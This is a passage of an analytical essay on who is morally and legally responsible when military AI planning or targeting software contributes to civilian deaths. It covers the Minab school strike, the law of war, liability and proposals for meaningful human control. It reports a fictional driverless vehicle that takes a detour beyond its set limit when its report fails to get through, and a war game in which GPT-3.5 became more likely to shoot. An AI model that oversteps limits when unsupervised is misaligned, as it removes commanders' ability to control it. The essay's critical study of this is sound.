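The commander was one of several people involved. Engineers rewarded the program for making the enemy retreat and did not ask where the enemy would go. Testers passed the program, a general bought it, planners checked the route, and the commander gave the order. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone whose own part was bad enough to justify serious blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this gets harder as the technology gets more complex.

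One reply to the gap argument is to divide the responsibility among all these people. This is attractive because the engineers, unlike the commander, could have made the program show the enemy's likely retreat. Matthias himself now looks well beyond the operator, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

But blame can be divided only if someone was at fault. If five people all did their work with reasonable care, none of them deserves blame for the deaths. If all five were slightly careless, each deserves a little blame, and the total may still seem far too small for twelve deaths. Another proposal is to hold everyone in the chain fully responsible, careless or not, so that they all have a reason to improve the system. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this does not settle whom to blame or praise, but the proposal might still prevent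 similar deaths.

### An old problem or a new one

Some critics think that machines have added nothing new to the problem of responsibility. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and argues that any gap in accountability comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Himmelreich suggests that there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine did but a human who had done the same thing would be. By that definition, the critics' view can be tested by imagining that a gifted captain, rather than the program, had proposed the move through the marsh.

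If the captain had no idea where the enemy would go, few people would blame him, and the deaths would be considered an accident of war. In that case the program creates no gap in responsibility, because a person in its place would not have been to blame either. But if the captain had fought this enemy a thousand times, had seen him run south every time, and never mentioned it, he would deserve a lot of blame. The program's training had captured the same pattern, yet it makes no sense to blame a program for failing to report it. So a gap can exist, though a narrow one, when the machine contains information that no person has seen.

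Engineers could try to close the gap by having the program display the enemy movements it predicts. If they could easily have done this and didn't, they deserve some of the blame and the gap disappears. But it may be impossible. Matthias notes that people can infer what a neural network has learned only from how it behaves. The army would then have to decide whether to use the program anyway, and whoever decides can be blamed for deciding badly. This supports Filler's view that institutions create the gap, at least when they know how little they can see inside the program.

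Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and objects only to weapons that make this typical. The Patriot and Minab cases do little to support his argument, because inquiries and reporters found many people who could have acted differently, but two well-studied failures cannot show what is typical. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, goes further than most critics and argues that even a real responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

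### Answering for the deaths without full blame

A person can owe an explanation for a bad result without deserving blame for it. Himmelreich imagines a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the rescue is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. If the decision was sensible, the commander is not to blame, but still has to explain it and perhaps apologise. Filler gives a harsher example from the US Navy. It relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

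This reply meets much of Sparrow's concern. He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. The brigade commander can tell them both, if she had reasons. She can say that she expected the marsh to lead to fewer deaths than a frontal attack, and that her staff had checked the enemy's likely line of retreat but got it wrong. If she can say only that the program ranked the move first, the relatives learn who gave the order but not why.

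A public inquiry can end the officer's career even if it finds no fault, and people who demand an explanation don't always separate it from blame. If she is the only one who has to answer, she may become a moral crumple zone for the engineers and the general who bought the program.

### Extending a person's will or replacing it

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that approving a machine's advice can leave a person with less control than launching an autonomous weapon. A will-extending system carries out what its user has decided, within limits the user set based on an understanding of the machine. Wood imagines a soldier who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. The weapon cannot reliably tell tanks from bulldozers, so he sends it at night, when bulldozers are less likely to be out. If it still hits a bulldozer, Wood thinks the soldier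 had control, just as he would if he threw a grenade into a building and killed someone he did not know was there.

The user of a will-offloading system defers to the machine instead of forming her own judgement. Wood's main example is decision-support software. An officer sees the software's recommendation before she has thought about the problem, so it influences everything she thinks afterwards, and she may trust the software more than herself. Wood thinks people who simply defer become "cogs in a machine", even if they formally make every decision to strike.

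The village case suggests that whether software extends a commander's will or replaces it depends at least as much on the commander as on the software. If she had already decided against a frontal attack, asked the program for ways round the ridge and compared the marsh with two other routes, the program would have extended her will. If she had asked it what to do and accepted the first item on the list, it would have replaced her will, even though the plan and the order were the same. Wood partly allows for this, since he says that design and training can make such software a real help to judgement. A commander can also make someone else's plan her own, as she does whenever she adopts an idea from her staff.

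But even the careful commander only partly meets Wood's standard, which requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects. Nobody on her staff had experience with a move like this one.

Offloading a decision to a machine does not by itself create a responsibility gap. An officer who stops thinking has usually chosen to, and Filler describes this as leaders surrendering their responsibility, not losing it to technology. That officer would deserve more blame than a commander who studied the plan and missed the same danger. The case is different if her superiors gave her eighty recommendations to approve in an hour, because they had then largely decided for her that she would not think each one through.

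### Refusing a better plan

Suppose the commander had refused the marsh, and the frontal attack had killed sixty of her soldiers and five farmers. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI option for a more predictable but less discriminating human one accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety", and has dirty hands too. Wood cites Fritz and Ross, who think people should sometimes defer to machines that judge better than they do.

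Whether the commander is to blame for refusing depends on what she had reason to believe. Suppose the staff expects the frontal attack to kill six civilians on average and the marsh move to kill one, plus any harm they cannot foresee. Counting only civilian deaths, the marsh move is better unless the unforeseen harm averages more than five deaths. The program's record might help her estimate that harm, but success on familiar problems is weak evidence about a move nobody has tried. Filler writes that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands, so he can't mean that refusing is always wrong. The evidence armies have published so far is thin, so a commander who distrusted an unfamiliar plan would usually have a good excuse. That excuse will get weaker if the tools build up a good record on unfamiliar problems.

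Her career gives her a separate reason to refuse. If she approves the move and villagers die, everyone can trace the deaths to her order. If she refuses, nobody will know how many would have died in the marsh, so caution protects her even when it leads to deaths. Software that logs every refusal could reverse this incentive. An officer who overruled the program and then lost sixty soldiers would face a record of the safer option she turned down, and her colleagues would learn to approve whatever the program recommended. Himmelreich's reply applies only where a commander has a real choice about taking the risk. An army that judges refusals purely by their results removes much of that choice, and the people who made that policy would share the blame for what their officers approve.

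## Who is liable in law

When software has contributed to an unlawful attack, a prosecutor must still find a person who broke a specific rule with the required state of mind. Trusting a program too much is not an offence in itself. Those who might be liable are the officer who approved the attack, that officer's superiors, the staff who prepared it and the company that wrote the software. The state may also owe compensation, whether or not anyone goes to prison.

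Breaking the law of war is not always a war crime. The Third Geneva Convention gives prisoners of war a right to musical instruments, but a guard who confiscates a guitar is not a war criminal, as *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) points out. Lawyers therefore ask separately whether an attack was illegal and whether anyone should be held accountable for it. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike on the Iranian school broke the law of war, and leaves American accountability to a sequel, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

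### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, sets duties for the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Beforehand, they have to do "everything feasible" to confirm that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military gain. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it accepts the duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

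The article covers methods of attack, so it applies to a proposed tactic as well as to a target. The brigade commander who sent her tanks across the marsh probably complied with it. Her staff had checked the distance to the nearest village and the enemy's likely line of retreat, and a court would judge her by the information reasonably available at the time. The deaths of twelve villagers do not by themselves make her attack unlawful.

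Planning software may make the duty more demanding. A commander with one workable plan can argue that nothing else was feasible. If the software lists ten, the commander may have to explain why he rejected one with the same chance of success and half the expected civilian deaths. The article does not protect the attacker's own troops, so a plan that needlessly gets forty of them killed may not break the law of war, though it could still lead to a charge under military law.

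Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify covers the whole targeting process, including the stages where decision-support systems classify objects. On this view, officers cannot accept a system's classification unchecked and verify only the later steps.

How much the law requires of a person depends on what that person can do. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kumar (2026) quotes commentators who think the duty to gather information can extend up the chain of command to the highest levels. On that view, the duty may also fall on whoever decides how fast officers must approve targets.

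There is a strong case that someone broke this rule at Minab. Rona thinks the attack "almost certainly" did. According to Just Security, it is hard to reconcile "everything feasible" with the use of years-old data on a fixed building when public satellite images showed its new purpose. Kumar adds that 28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Someone may also have failed to suspend the attack. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile, and that the second missile hit that room. Whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles depends on how much time passed between them and whether anyone was watching.

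The American defence would be that the soldiers acted in good faith. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, soldiers are to judge targets in good faith on the information available to them, and poor military judgement alone is not a breach. Since 2023, they are also to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Good faith is a weaker defence when the military's own procedure called for a check against current images and nobody made it.

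Lawyers are less sure that the strike broke the separate rule against attacking civilian objects. Just Security argues that it did on its face, because the building was a school regardless of what the officers believed. Rona doubts that it did if the officers honestly believed the building was a military target. The ban on excessive civilian harm adds little, because an officer who thinks a building is a naval store would not know to weigh harm to pupils against the military gain.

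### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

An officer who attacks a building he knows is a school acts with intent. He is reckless if he realises there is a substantial risk that it is a school and attacks anyway without a good reason. He is negligent if the risk never occurs to him but a careful officer would have seen it. Nobody has published evidence of intent at Minab, so whether anyone could be convicted of a war crime depends largely on recklessness.

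The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". Unless a provision sets another standard, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have read this as excluding recklessness. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by a stale database entry falls well short of this standard. Rona, who helped draft the court's definitions of crimes, says the drafters chose not to make failure to take precautions a crime because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. The court has no jurisdiction over Minab in any case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

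The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. According to Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited*, the judges held that attacks on civilians were wilful if the attackers acted "either deliberately against civilians or through recklessness". Kumar relies on this judgment, and on a former prosecutor at the tribunal who said that "wilful" included a high degree of recklessness. More than 100 experts in international law said in a statement published by Just Security that Minab could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

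Other scholars read the cases more narrowly. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, found that international tribunals accept recklessness, but "only in specific, limited conditions". Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, see significant evidence that some supposed mistakes are criminal. A 2024 draft of the article also proposes reforming how both American law and the law of armed conflict treat recklessness.

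The Sarajevo case is also an imperfect precedent. Galić's forces fired inaccurate weapons into a city they knew was full of civilians. The missiles at Minab were precise and apparently hit the building the officers meant to hit, but the risk was that the officers had misidentified it. A court could apply the same principle to that risk, but it would need proof that a particular person recognised it.

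A court would also have to decide how to measure the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one target entry in 500 is badly wrong. An officer who approves a single target takes a 0.2 per cent risk of hitting the wrong building, which few judges would call substantial. For a commander who approves 1,000 targets, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Criminal courts usually examine one attack at a time, which favours the commander. A prosecutor could answer that even a small risk is unjustifiable when an internet search would have removed it. The case would be much stronger if the commander knew which entries were old, since those would carry a higher risk.

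American practice is stricter about requiring intent. Kumar explains that in the US military "willfully" generally means deliberately. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some of its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It still concluded that no war crime had occurred, because the term is typically reserved for intentional acts, and imposed only minor discipline.

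Rona thinks prosecutors could still use the US War Crimes Act. The act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to protect, as far as possible, hospitals, historic monuments and buildings used for worship, charity, art or science. Schools are not on the list, but Rona thinks it is no stretch to include one, especially in an Islamic republic. On this reading, failing to take precautions is a crime under American law even though it is not one under the Rome Statute. A defence lawyer would object that courts should not extend criminal statutes by analogy.

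Rona expects no such prosecution under the present administration. A later administration could still prosecute, because the act allows the death penalty when victims die, and American law sets no time limit on prosecuting capital crimes. A junior officer who only carried out the strike would have a good defence, since subordinates are liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful.

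### The UN mission's finding and its critics

On 17 September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in its strikes on a school at Minab and a sports centre in Lamerd. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission considered the failure to update and confirm the intelligence on the school worse than negligence. In the mission's view, the United States aimed at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

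This wording describes recklessness, and awareness is the hardest part of it to prove. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes the mission acknowledging that the United States had not answered the mission's questions or fully disclosed its own investigation. The best public evidence of awareness is CNN's report of warnings about outdated intelligence, but those warnings may not have mentioned this building.

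The mission also called the strike an indiscriminate attack. As Rona noted in March, that charge normally applies when the attacker is indifferent to what the weapon will hit. The officers who planned the strike, however, appear to have cared which building they hit and to have been wrong about what it was. The mission's reasoning is strongest if going ahead despite a known risk of error counts as a form of indifference.

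According to AsiaOne, the United States was relying on faulty intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Most other accounts describe the intelligence as an old entry for a military building. If officers were pursuing a person, somebody must have considered recent information about the site, and the failure to notice a school would be harder to excuse.

Some critics of the report have little sympathy for the American position. One, writing at Opinio Juris, has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict, but finds the mission's analysis of them unconvincing. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), published by Lawfare, argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

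"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is about a state, while war crimes trials are of individuals. The mission can't bring criminal cases itself, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission's report strongly supports a full investigation, but a prosecutor would still have to establish what each officer knew.

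### Why command responsibility fits badly

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished. The crimes must also result from the commanders' failure to control those forces properly. For civilian superiors, a prosecutor must show that they knew or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes. Just Security applies this stricter test to commanders generally, which makes military commanders seem less likely to be liable than they are.

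The "should have known" rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A program can't commit one, and an officer who honestly relied on it may not have committed one either. The rule may therefore not cover a general who ought to have realised that a program was unreliable, even though "should have known" is a low threshold.

Suppose a general puts a targeting program into service despite alarming test results. He tells a lieutenant that it works well, and she approves a strike that kills a family. She believed the target was military, so she has committed no war crime, and the general cannot be responsible for one under Article 28. If he had instead ignored reports that she was murdering prisoners, Article 28 would easily apply to him. He may be equally careless in both cases, but he avoids liability under Article 28 in the first because his careless assurance misled the lieutenant.

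Treating the program as the commander's subordinate would not solve this. A commander cannot punish a program or hand it over to prosecutors, and he would be expected to have known about a fault in the program rather than a crime. Legislators could make it an offence to field a dangerous system negligently, but this new offence would have little in common with command responsibility.

The dispute over recklessness therefore affects superiors too. If a reckless strike is a war crime and the approving officer at Minab was reckless, that officer committed a crime, and a superior who should have known about it could be liable. If only intentional attacks count, probably neither the officer nor the superior is liable.

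Superiors can also be liable for their own acts. If the general knew that the program often marked civilians and ordered its use anyway, a prosecutor could try to charge him directly for that order. The same applies to any senior officer who received the warnings CNN described and ordered the strikes to proceed. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind Minab may be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the attack. He suggests that prosecutors could use Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's talk of "maximum lethality" and "stupid rules of engagement" against him, but only if they can connect it to a change in the rules that led to the strike. Nobody has publicly shown such a connection.

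### Staff officers and dereliction of duty

Prosecution is easier under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. A service member commits dereliction if he had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect. The prosecution does not have to prove that he meant to hit a school. Just Security considers this the more realistic charge for the Minab strike.

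The charge is also the most useful one for failures in preparing a plan. It could apply to an analyst who was assigned to update a target entry and didn't, or to a planner who skipped a required check because the software had ranked the site highly. It could even apply when a bad tactic harms only the army's own soldiers, whom Article 57 does not protect.

The main difficulty in applying the article to Minab is identifying the individual responsible. It is unclear which office was responsible for the entry, and the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 did the job properly. A military lawyer also reviews proposed targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same stale classification would not have exposed the error. The article applies only to people subject to military law, so it would not normally cover a civilian analyst at the intelligence agency. It also does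 not punish honest inability, so an officer who tried to check eighty recommendations in an hour and failed has a decent defence, and the court might ask who assigned him that many.

The penalties for dereliction are modest compared with those for a war crime, and some people will find it grotesque to treat the deaths of 120 pupils as a failure to do paperwork. But a conviction for dereliction might be worth more to the relatives than a war crimes charge that never comes to trial. The Pentagon's investigation cannot convict anyone. Kumar describes it as an administrative inquiry in which a general from outside the chain of command of those involved establishes facts and recommends further action.

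### The company that wrote the software

The law of war is hard to apply to developers, because engineers who write a planning program years before an attack do not usually "plan or decide upon" it. They could in principle be criminally liable for assisting a war crime, but a prosecutor would normally have to show that they knew much more about the crime than the general fact that armies use software.

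Civil claims also face large obstacles in American courts. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the computerised air-defence system Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Relatives and others sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that Congress did not intend the military or its suppliers to owe a duty of care to people whom American forces attack in combat. If families from Minab sued the maker of a targeting program, a court would probably dismiss their claims for the same reason.

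*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives suppliers a further defence outside combat. A supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The disclosure condition gives a company a reason to tell the military where its program fails. An engineer who hid a known fault could lose the defence and might also be charged with fraud.

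None of this would matter much if the software worked as designed. At Minab the false label came from government records, and no one has shown that Maven malfunctioned. Its designers might deserve criticism for not having it check its data against public sources, but that omission would fall well short of making them legally liable.

### The state

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in principle, because no one has to prove a guilty mind, only that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke one of its obligations. Under a 1907 Hague convention that binds the United States, a country at war is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The officers who aimed the missiles were members of those forces, so the United States is responsible for their acts whether they relied on a database, a program or each other. If they failed to take feasible precautions,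 it owes reparation even if all of them are acquitted.

State responsibility also covers failures that would be hard to address in the trial of an individual, such as a decade of neglect of a target database. Hathaway and Khan argue that states, as well as individuals, have a legal responsibility to prevent certain mistakes. Kumar also cites a ProPublica investigation which found that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams had been dismantled under Hegseth. If those cuts removed a feasible check, they would strengthen a claim against the state, whoever made the final decision.

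Such a claim can be hard to collect on, because states usually have to consent before an international court can judge them. Iran brought the airliner case to the International Court of Justice under treaties that gave the court jurisdiction, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The United States has since withdrawn from one of those treaties, a treaty of friendship with Iran, and the other covered only civil aviation. The Pentagon has also made voluntary payments after other strikes, but Kumar notes that it does so without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to meet the international standard of reparation.

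States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. The United States has begun investigating Minab but has not released the results, so the families cannot tell whether the investigation has been adequate.

### Weapon rules that leave out advice

Most of these rules apply after something has gone wrong. Governments have also written rules that apply before a weapon enters service, but these often don't cover programs that only give advice.

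The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgement is appropriate. American diplomats have defended the word as flexible, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. They also distinguish human judgement from manual control. New weapons that select and engage targets by themselves generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

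The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It defines semi-autonomous systems to include weapons that cue targets to an operator or prioritise them, so it would apply to an armed fighter whose software tells the pilot when to fire. It does not cover a planning program that runs on a headquarters computer and is not part of a weapon. An officer can therefore use such a program to choose a thousand targets without the directive's special review, in which several of the Pentagon's most senior officials may have to approve a drone that chooses even one target by itself.

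Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Planning software is not a weapon, but lawyers can argue that it is a means of warfare, or that choosing targets with it is a method. There are good practical reasons to review it either way. However, a review determines whether the law would prohibit a system's use in some or all circumstances, and most planning tools have many lawful uses. The review does not assess individual tactical decisions, such as whether to cross a particular marsh, and it may be out of date after the next software update.

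The newest international effort may have a similar limit. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Earlier drafts defined these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. If the experts keep that definition, the rules might cover Ukrainian drones that choose their own target, but not Maven, because a person approves each strike.

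Some statements are broader. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That wording would cover decision-support systems, but according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that expressly mentions decision-support systems. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but it is not binding. Even a binding rule that humans must be involved might have changed nothing at Minab, because according to every published account, humans were involved there.

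Suppliers can limit the use of their products by contract. Rona sees handing life-and-death decisions to machines as central to the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. But Anthropic's ban on use in fully autonomous weapons still allowed Claude to help military staff find targets that a person then approves. A broader limit would have been hard to enforce, since a supplier may be unable to see what officers do with its model on a classified network. A contract also binds only those who sign it. The supplier can sue or withdraw its product, but the government can turn to a competitor with fewer conditions, and the victims of an attack normally cannot sue under the agreement.

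## Proposals for keeping the commander in control

Rules such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 call for human judgment but do not specify what that requires in practice. Several writers have tried to describe what a commander would need to have, know or do to be in real control.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, and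 it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A planning program can fail in the same way. Suppose it always sends tanks around villages, and the staff concludes that it does this to protect civilians. If it avoids villages only because narrow streets slow the tanks down, it will send them through a village with wide streets.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She does not have to supervise the system constantly or be near it. The two conditions do not guarantee decent behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can meet both, and is then plainly to blame.

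Giving the commander only a final yes or no can fail both conditions. Suppose a program presents a brigade commander with one plan to approve or reject. She cares most about keeping losses low, but the engineers gave more weight to speed. If she approves the plan, she gets the engineers' priorities, and if she rejects it, the program produces another using the same weights. Tracking fails because her answer can stop a plan but never makes the program respond to her reasons.

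Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent and means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The battle managers in the DASH-2 experiment would have been in this position if nobody had told them that their tool lacked weather data. A one-line warning on the screen would have solved the problem, so tracing is sometimes easy to achieve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check reasonably easy.

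The conditions are hard to use as a checklist because they leave open whose reasons the system should track and how reliably. "In a position to understand" is also a lenient standard, since a commander who was given the manual but never read it might meet it. The standard would help to establish blame after harm occurs, but it wouldn't prevent the harm. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) aimed to remove an ambiguity in the concept and make it easier to put into practice.

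### Giving a machine the commander's intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, prefer the term "command" to "control". By control they mean direct oversight with the power to intervene, which requires a radio link that an enemy can jam and loses much of the machine's speed. They propose extending mission command to machines, so that the commander sets the intent and the limits and the machine works out the rest. The disagreement is partly about words, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a person can control a system from far away.

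In their one worked case, which is fictional, a commander has to send an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. Under the orders, concealment comes before speed, and the vehicle must report, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a report, which does not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

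Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative expected from a human subordinate. For a wounded soldier it was probably the right choice. But the limit no longer restrained the vehicle when nobody could enforce it, and the vehicle was well into the detour by the time the commander approved. An armed machine that treated its limits this way would be most likely to exceed them when its operator could not call it off. The commander could have prevented the problem by saying which limits were firm and what to do if no answer came. A good order might allow a longer travel time but forbid the vehicle to enter a village under any circumstances.

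This kind of command requires the commander to put the intent into a form the machine can process, train with the machine, and know what it can and cannot do. Knowing what it can do is difficult because people misread machines. In one hypothetical example, a supply vehicle follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because of a quirk in its reward function, and the soldiers think it has bonded with him.

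It is even harder to establish whether the machine has understood the intent. In the story, the vehicle repeats its orders back, but a machine can repeat an order correctly and still miss its purpose. A better test would be to ask what it would do if the bridge were gone. Hepworth and colleagues concede that although researchers have studied how well people understand machines, machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They also want to secure accountability at the level of the military unit, which fits poorly with the tracing condition unless someone in the unit knows that he or she is responsible for dealing with the machine's limits.

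### Building preferences into the software

Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, think the commander's final approval comes too late, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets by then. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, they propose building the commander's preferences into the software so that those preferences influence every step.

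One proposal describes a system's behaviour as a mixture of frequencies, like a sound. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A(f) is the software's activity at each frequency f, W(f) is the weight applied to that activity, and S(f) is the resulting behaviour. If the weights work as they do in an audio filter, a weight of 1 leaves an activity unchanged and a weight of 0.2 cuts it to a fifth. The software could then keep to the mission's purpose while reducing sudden improvisations.

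But the speed of a change is a poor guide to its importance. When enemy soldiers raise their hands, the situation changes in a second, and the system must respond at once. The weights can strengthen quick reactions as well as weaken them, but someone has to decide in advance which ones to strengthen. The article does not explain how to turn an order such as "keep losses low" into weights, and it defines S as the resulting behaviour in one place and as supervisory constraints in another. Software that is given a preference may also fail to act on it sensibly. In the Taiwan war game, for example, the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to shoot.

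Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, would also require the software to stop for a human decision at defined escalation thresholds, show its outputs in a form that people can inspect, and keep a log for auditors. The commander would have to set the thresholds according to the risk of the mission. Too many stops would bring back the delays the scheme is meant to avoid, and officers would probably start approving steps without checking them. A few stops at steps that are hard to reverse, such as committing the reserve, would be more useful than dozens spread evenly through the plan.

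### Authorising actions in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an advance control directive for machines that act too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. In it, a commander would authorise certain actions before the operation, much as many hospitals let patients record which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide. The directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can handle, list the permitted missions, record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's.

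The commander would prepare by rehearsing with the system in simulations that run at a human pace. Engineers would slow the simulation down for a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speed it up for an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks. Lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators would help. The preparation would take many hours, and Devitt thinks it calls for a patient, detail-minded officer who may be quite unlike a traditional battlefield commander.

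A useful idea from medicine is that consent has to be informed. If officials hide a weapon's test failures from a commander, her signature should not make her responsible for those failures. That would shift much of the blame to the people who withheld the results, such as a general who assures a lieutenant that a bad program works well.

The record of care directives in medicine is also the best argument against the proposal. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that, unlike a patient, a machine can't change its mind, and that engineers can restrict it to a few functions. This reply is fair for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but it works less well for a program that invents tactics, because a directive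 can authorise only what its writers have imagined. For an unfamiliar tactic, the useful parts of the directive would be its lists of what the machine may never do and when it must ask.

### Spreading judgement over design, command and use

The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes an invented case in which a drone finds enemy soldiers in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone asks its operator for permission to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. A planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and a developer had written software that could fire without an answer, so asking only whether the operator had control would miss most of what went wrong.

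Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data, the tests and what the screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the system and set limits on area, time and type of target. Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways have the least control of the three. Commanders need to understand the risks thoroughly, but they don't need to be able to write code.

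DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, considers control meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes, and argues that less human involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father walking with two small children towards a busy road. The father trusts his own daughter to stop because he has taught her for years, but he may have to take the neighbour's child by the hand.

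The rule is sensible up to a point, but control at one stage can't fully replace control at another. Testing can't show whether a family will be sheltering in a trench on the night of an attack, and by then it is too late for an operator to fix bad training data. The Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects its target. Three of the four earlier definitions that DiNapoli compares also require some means of intervening or aborting. He rejects that requirement as too narrow and at odds with what states already do.

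Also, when many people share control, each can easily assume that someone else has done the checking. To prevent this, a named person at each stage could sign a short statement of what they checked and what the next person still has to check. For example, the designer might write that the program has no weather data, and the commander would then have to assign someone to look at the forecast.

### Slowing down

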